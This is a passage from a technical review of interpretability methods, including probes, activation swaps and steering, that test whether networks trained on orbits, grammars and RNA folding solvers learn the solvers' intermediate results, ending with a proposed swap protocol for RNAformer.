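Even if fine-tuning erased nothing, it might fail to reveal information that the network contains, such as the direction of the force. Gravity always points from the planet to the star, and the input includes both positions. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for directions at right angles. The plain network averaged 0.337, and the best version 0.544. Yet a network can hardly continue an orbit without representing where the planet is relative to the star, so the low scores seem to reflect how these networks learn from a few labels more than what information they contain.

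Results for the board game Othello are a reason for similar caution. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello games. On the inductive bias probe, it scored no better than an untrained one and was worse at distinguishing boards. But when they fine-tuned both on many games to predict which player had more pieces, the trained network got 95.6% right and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained network had learned a lot about the board that the probe, with its small data sets, did not detect.

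The oracle learned the forces from the same labels, which could be taken to show that the task was feasible. But it received only the six state numbers, so it had no irrelevant information to rely on. A better control would be a network that is known to represent forces, such as the two-position network of Liu and colleagues, and that has to learn from the same labels. If this network scored high on the inductive bias probe, low scores for other networks would be more convincing. If it also scored low, the probe would be too insensitive to settle the question.

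Another reply is that a law is more useful than a good forecast because it transfers to other problems. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Newton's formulas also apply to cannonballs and tides, while Kepler's do not. This is a reason to care about transfer, but a network that fails to transfer may still have learned a correct calculation that works only as a fixed step towards its usual output.

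### What carries over to folding

Folding researchers could easily run the same tests, because RNAfold can compute energies for as many strands as they want. The energy gap between the best structure and the next clearly different one would be a harder target than the minimum energy, because the training folds don't include it. The minimum energy would be too easy, since the student already predicts the fold, and counting the fold's G–C pairs gives a fair estimate of its energy.

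The dispute over orbits suggests testing the same student network both ways, with a linear probe on the unchanged network and with full fine-tuning, using the same varied strands for both. Repeating the tests on an untrained copy would show how much of each result comes from training done during the test. Programs that keep the folding recursions and learn only the energies, such as the one by Krueger and colleagues, could serve as a positive control. If the tests could not detect energies in a program that certainly uses them, a negative result on RNAformer would be weak evidence that it had not learned them.

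Vafa and colleagues also found that their Othello networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the result often had the wrong pieces but the right legal moves. This applies almost directly to folding, because training similarly encourages a folding student to treat two strands alike if they have the same fold, even if one fold is barely stable and the other is favored by 10 kcal/mol.

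Shortening the context would not work in the same way for RNA folding. The last two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, but the first base of a strand may pair with the last, so a network given only nearby bases would lack necessary information. The folding recurrence is local in that the answer for an interval depends only on shorter intervals inside it. An equivalent restriction would let each cell of the network's grid receive information only from the cells for those shorter intervals. If the orbit results extend to folding, a network with this restriction might represent RNAfold's partial energies more clearly than RNAformer does and still score lower.

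A correctly timed ellipse matches every orbit in the training data exactly, so even perfect accuracy cannot rule out that a network uses ellipses rather than Newton's law. The known shortcuts for RNA folding, such as pairing the longest complementary stretches, are only approximately right. Near-perfect agreement with RNAfold on strands where these shortcuts fail would therefore be stronger evidence that a network has learned the underlying model than near-perfect orbit predictions are.

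## Looking for the solver's intermediate results inside the network

While RNAfold folds GGGAAAACCC, it stores energies of +4.6, +1.3 and −2.0 kcal/mol for intervals of increasing length. If a student has learned the same mechanism, its *activations*, the values a network computes between its input and its output, should include numbers that play the roles of these energies. Those for short intervals should appear before those for longer ones, and altering one should change the predicted pairs as altering the corresponding energy would in RNAfold.

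No published study seems to have tested this on RNAformer or any other network trained on RNAfold's outputs. The closest work examines networks trained on artificial grammars, physical simulations and proteins.

### Probes and their controls

A researcher could look for V(2, 9) in RNAformer with a linear probe, which predicts V(i, j) from the numbers in cell (i, j) of the network's grid. The researcher would fit one set of weights across many strands and intervals, then test the probe on new strands.

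A probe can do fairly well even if the network has learned nothing relevant, so its accuracy means little without comparisons. One comparison is with an untrained copy of the network, whose random weights still mix the inputs in ways a probe can use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from artificial grammars and probed them for the hidden symbols that had generated each sequence. For one of the hardest grammars, probes on an untrained network identified between 45% and 71% of the symbols, depending on the level of the grammar, while guessing would identify about a third. Probes on the trained network identified between 86% and 100%.

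Another comparison gives the probe only the network's input. If this baseline is designed worse than the probe on the network, it makes the network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained a probe to read the total internal energy of a turbulent gas from a network that simulates it. The probe's average error was 36.9%, compared with 58.5% for a linear fit to the raw inputs. But in this simulation, this energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over all points, and pressure is one of the inputs, so a linear fit should have been almost exact. It probably did badly because it had a separate weight for every point, while the probe used the same weights everywhere.

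Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can learn by itself, rather than read from the network. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it from a network's activations. At one layer, a linear probe predicted a feature of the sentence's parse with 80% accuracy and the random labels with 60%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy by one percentage point on the parse feature and ten on the random labels, so the more powerful probe had mainly become better at learning arbitrary labels.

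Even if a probe passes all these tests, it doesn't show that the network uses the values the probe recovers, just as the readable forces in the orbit networks didn't show that those networks used them. Suppose a student scores every possible helix by its length and number of G–C pairs, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. These scores correlate with V(i, j), because long helices rich in G and C have low energies. A probe for V(i, j) would therefore partly succeed, although the student never compares one interval's best structure with another's.

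### Swapping activations between inputs

Testing whether the network uses an intermediate result requires an intervention. He and colleagues used an *activation swap*. In this method, a researcher saves some activations from a run on a donor input and puts them in the same places during a run on a recipient input, so that all later steps work with the donor's values. In a related method, *steering*, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, such as the probe's weights, to the activations to push a quantity up or down.

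Nearly any large change to the activations will affect the output, so a swap needs to be compared with random changes of the same size. The effect also has to be specific, because if a swap makes the network output the donor's structure, the swapped activations may hold the final answer instead of a partial result.

### Grammar networks and the inside–outside algorithm

The best-studied relatives of a folding student are transformers that learn to fill in missing words in sentences from a known grammar. The best possible predictions come from the *inside–outside algorithm*. Its first half computes, for every stretch of words i to j and every grammar symbol A, the probability that A produces exactly those words:

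$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\ \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j).$$

This is the folding recurrence with probabilities in place of energies. It multiplies where RNAfold adds, and sums over alternatives where RNAfold takes the minimum. RNA programs make the same change to compute pair probabilities. The second half of the algorithm works from long stretches to short ones and computes how well each stretch fits the rest of the sentence.

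Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer with a modified form of attention can run this algorithm on all sentences of up to L words using 2L − 1 layers. Each layer handles stretches of words of one length, going from the shortest to the longest and then back down. For an English grammar with 1,600 symbols and sentences of 25 words, the construction needs about 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each. BERT, a well-known language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An approximate version of the construction needs only 15 heads per layer, but just as many layers. Its F1 score for recovering parses is 71, compared with 79 for the exact algorithm.

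The proof shows what a transformer could do, so Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers on sentences generated from the grammar. They then probed the last layer for the inside–outside algorithm's probability that a stretch of words forms a phrase. The table shows the correlation between the predictions of a small neural network probe and the true values for English sentences.

| Layers in the network | 2-word stretches | 5-word stretches | 10-word stretches |
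|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Zhao and colleagues take the high correlations as a sign that training encourages networks to approximate the algorithm. The first row makes this much less convincing, because the correlation was already 0.68 in a network with one layer, which can hardly build ten-word phrases from shorter ones. Most of the readable information probably comes from something simpler, such as which words tend to begin and end phrases. The deeper networks may compute part of the rest, but going from three layers to 12 made little difference.

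The grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li leave less room for such cues. They generate sequences of up to 729 symbols, with only three different symbols at most levels, so short passages are highly ambiguous. Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers to predict the next symbol and could read the hidden symbol for a phrase from the activations at the phrase's last position. They also measured how strongly positions attend to one another, after subtracting the average attention between positions the same distance apart. The ends of phrases attended most strongly to the ends of the neighbouring phrases. Dynamic programming needs this connection because it can join a stretch ending at position i to the next one, ending at position j, only if j receives the result stored at i.

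However, the probes tested only for phrases in the correct parse. A solver also stores results for stretches of words that are not phrases in the final parse, and it needs those results to choose the best parse. A network that identified the correct phrases by some other method would therefore pass the same test.

### A grammar network that learns in stages

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used a grammar simple enough that one can calculate how well a predictor can do with partial knowledge of the rules. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three symbols. Two more rounds of expansion produce a sentence of 8 to 27 visible symbols. Each level has eight possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has two rules for expanding into a pair and 16 for expanding into a triple.

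The network predicts the last symbol of a sentence from all the others. Parley tested the network on sentences in which every expansion was a triple. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 has this form, and there are more than 10¹⁶ possible ones, so memorising them would not work.

Suppose such a sentence ends in a, b, c. One rule may have produced all three symbols, or one rule may have produced b and c while a belongs to the phrase before. A predictor that looks only at these symbols can't tell which. Parley calculated its lowest possible loss as approximately

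$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2,$$

where v = 8 is the number of symbols per level and f = 1/4 is the share of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. This gives 1.21, which is as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely symbols. If the predictor knows that the last three symbols belong together, the second term disappears. The loss is then 0.69, as for a choice between two. Predictors that know the bottom two levels of rules, or all three, can do better still, and Parley computed their losses with versions of the inside–outside algorithm.

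The network's loss fell in steps during training and levelled off near each of these values in turn. At each plateau, Parley trained linear probes to read three of the hidden symbols.

| Stage | Predictor with the same loss | Hidden symbol that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | looks at the last three symbols only | none of the three |
| 1b | also knows that they form one phrase | the parent of symbols 22–24 |
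| 2 | knows two levels of rules | the parent of symbols 19–21 |
| 3 | knows all three levels | the symbol that produced symbols 1–9 |

Each symbol became readable when the network needed it. For example, if symbols 22 to 24 form a phrase, the last three symbols almost certainly do too. This relationship separates stage 1b from stage 1a.

The order of the layers also fits the inside–outside algorithm. In fully trained networks with six or 12 layers, the symbol that produced the first nine positions was fully readable by about the middle layer. Parley then trained a new output step on each layer to test how well it could predict the missing symbol from that layer. The predictions kept improving through the second half of the network. The network seems to build the hidden symbols first and then use them to refine its answer, like the two halves of the algorithm.

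Networks with three layers never reached the lowest loss on this task, even though Parley widened them until they had about as many parameters as the six-layer network, trained them for about ten million steps and tried various training settings. Three layers were enough when every training sentence used only triples, so the difficulty lies in working out where the phrases begin and end. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum, but the failed training doesn't prove that three are too few, since better settings might exist. Networks with six layers trained better and more reliably than those with four, and 12 layers brought almost no further gain.

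For sentences of 27 symbols, Zhao and colleagues' construction would use 53 layers. Six layers were enough here, presumably because the grammar has only three levels and a network can process all the phrases on one level at once. In the folding recurrence, every stacked pair adds a level, so a fold with 20 nested pairs has at least 20 levels. Because a network could save steps by treating a whole helix as one unit, it is hard to say how many layers a folding student needs. A need for many layers would help explain why recycling improved RNAformer.

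Parley's evidence is more detailed than the earlier studies', but it also comes from probes and losses, without interventions. A network could reach the same loss with any procedure that uses the same information. These networks learned from sentences rather than from a solver's parses. The transformers that Khalighinejad and colleagues trained on CKY's parses did poorly when the grammar was very ambiguous.

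The comparison with folding is also limited because, with Parley's settings, a complete sentence almost always has only one possible parse. The network has to find that parse, but unlike RNAfold, it rarely has to choose between several that fit.

### Interventions on physics networks

The best evidence that a network uses a physical quantity that can be read from its activations comes from other fields. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) examines Walrus, a transformer trained to predict the next state of simulated fluids, gases, chemical reactions and other systems. The researchers averaged its activations over simulations with vortices and subtracted the average over simulations with smooth flow. Adding this difference to the activations produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed vortices from a swirling one. They used the same method to make fluids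 mix more or less and to make the simulated systems evolve faster or slower.

The vortex difference also turned moving spots into spirals in a simulation of two reacting chemicals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned a general concept of rotation, but no fluid rotates in that system, so the network may only be drawing spirals. They raise a similar doubt about the vortices, asking whether Walrus simulates consistent physics or only makes the output look different. Some runs support this doubt, because subtracting the vortex difference inverted the pressure pattern, when a loss of rotation should have flattened it.

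*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of networks that generate video, reports that steering towards rightward motion made some objects roll right that would otherwise have rolled left. In the control, steering the same videos towards leftward motion reversed none of them.

Other networks don't store a quantity in such a convenient form. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction of a moving ball in networks that process video. They trained a probe to read the direction, removed the information it used, and trained another. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before probes could no longer read the direction. Steering with one probe's weights left the direction more than 80° from the target, while steering with all of them brought it to within half a degree. But they measured the result with a probe, so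 part of this success follows from the method, and the experiment doesn't show that the network's own predictions changed.

For a folding student, a failed attempt to steer V(i, j) with one probe would therefore be weak evidence, because the energy could be spread over many sets of weights. Swapping a cell's entire contents avoids the problem, because the researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes the energy.

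### Swaps in protein-folding networks

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) made such swaps in ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, which predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Like RNAformer, these networks keep a grid with a cell for each pair of positions. They also keep a separate list of numbers for each position.

Lu and colleagues chose pairs of proteins in which a region forms a helix in one and a hairpin in the other. They copied the activations for that region from one protein (the donor) into the other (the recipient) in all 48 blocks, and the recipient took on the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. They then repeated the successful cases one block at a time. In ESMFold and OpenFold, copying the activations for single positions worked in early blocks, and copying those for pairs of positions worked in later ones. In a test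 on contacts between distant parts of a protein, copying the pair activations produced the donor's contacts in 46% to 73% of cases, compared with 6% to 9% for random changes of the same size.

They also steered the networks. Giving two neighbouring segments opposite charges in the early blocks often turned them into a hairpin, and giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart. In later blocks, the distance between two positions could be read from their cell in the grid, and steering it lower also produced hairpins. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) found that distances in ESMFold can be read from the grid but hardly at all from the lists for single positions, so the grid is the natural place to look in RNAformer too.

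These experiments show that the networks use charges and distances to predict a structure. The experiments can't show that the networks follow a particular solver's procedure, because the networks were trained on natural structures rather than a solver's outputs. For the same reason, nobody can calculate exactly what a protein should look like after a swap. RNAfold can calculate the expected structure for a network trained on its outputs.

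Studies of RNA networks have not gone this far. *SAE-RNA* (2025) identifies features in an RNA language model that respond to helices and hairpins, but that model learned from sequences alone. Grigorashvili and colleagues inferred PredPair's internal stacking energies mainly from its predictions.

### A protocol for a folding student

A test on a student like RNAformer could go as follows:

1. Fold many strands with RNAfold's recurrence and save V(i, j) for every interval whose ends can pair.
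2. For each block and each pass through the network, train a linear probe to predict V(i, j) from cell (i, j), and test it on new strands.
3. Repeat this with an untrained copy of the network, with simple features of the interval's sequence in place of the activations, and with the energies shuffled among intervals of the same length.
4. Check whether the energies of short intervals become readable in earlier blocks than those of long ones.
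5. Swap the cells for one interval between two strands, and compare the student's output with that of the recurrence after the same swap in its tables.

The probe results should include separate scores for intervals that don't appear in the final structure. A network that represented only the final structure might still allow a probe to estimate energies for the pairs in it, but it would not need to represent energies for the other intervals. If folding students resemble Parley's networks, V(i, j) should become readable in the first half of the computation, and the final choice of pairs should settle later.

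The sequence features in step 3 should include the length and base composition of the interval and the strength of its longest possible helix. If the activations predict V(i, j) no better than these features do, the student may be using a rule of thumb.

In the swap, GGAAAAAACC is the recipient and UGGAAAACCU is the donor. The energies here are rounded and leave out small terms for bases next to the ends of a helix.

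In the recipient, the pair 2–9 closes a loop of six As. Starting such a loop adds 5.4, and the As next to the pair add about −1.0, so V(2, 9) is +4.4. Stacking the pair 1–10 on it adds −3.3. The total is +1.1, so RNAfold leaves the strand unpaired.

In the donor, the interval from 2 to 9 is GGAAAACC. It can form two G–C pairs around a loop of four As, so V(2, 9) is +1.3, the same partial result as in GGGAAAACCC. But positions 1 and 10 are both U and can't pair, so no outer pair offsets the positive energy. RNAfold leaves this strand unpaired too.

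Now we put the donor's results for the interval from 2 to 9 into the recipient's tables. Positions 2 and 9 are G and C in both strands, so the stack with the outer pair still contributes −3.3. The total is 1.3 − 3.3 = −2.0, and the recurrence returns a hairpin with three pairs.

| Case | V(2, 9) | Total with 1–10 paired | Recurrence's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GGAAAAAACC | +4.4 | +1.1 | unpaired |
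| Donor, UGGAAAACCU | +1.3 | cannot pair | unpaired |
| Recipient with the donor's interval | +1.3 | −2.0 | three-pair hairpin |
| Recipient with a weaker two-pair interval | +4.0 | +0.7 | unpaired |

In the student, the researcher would swap every cell whose row and column both lie between 2 and 9. If the student uses partial energies as RNAfold does, it should then predict the pair 1–10, even though it predicts no pairs for either strand without the swap and the cell for that pair isn't swapped. A student that copied the donor's answer would predict no pairs.

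The last row tests for a different shortcut, counting pairs. A student that did this might accept any helix of three pairs, and it would also pass the first swap. Swapping in an interval that has two pairs but a V(2, 9) of +4.0 should leave the strand unpaired. With many donors, the researcher could plot how often the outer pair appears against V(2, 9). The recurrence predicts a switch at +3.3. A switch at +2.9, for example, would suggest that the student has the right mechanism with slightly wrong energies, whereas no relation to V(2, 9) would count against that mechanism.

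The test should use longer strands, because RNAformer may behave oddly on strands much shorter than most of its training sequences. The timing of the swap also matters. When Lu and colleagues swapped grid cells in ESMFold's first block, later blocks gradually restored the recipient's values. A researcher would therefore have to try the swap in each block separately and in several neighbouring blocks together, and also in each pass if the network uses recycling.

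Even if none of these swaps worked, the student might still run a version of the recurrence. It could store the energy of the interval from 2 to 9 in other cells of row 2 or column 9, or combine intervals in an order that never produces V(2, 9). Swapping whole rows and columns would detect the first case, but it would also copy more of the donor's other information. For the second, the researcher would have to work out which partial results a more parallel algorithm needs and look for those.
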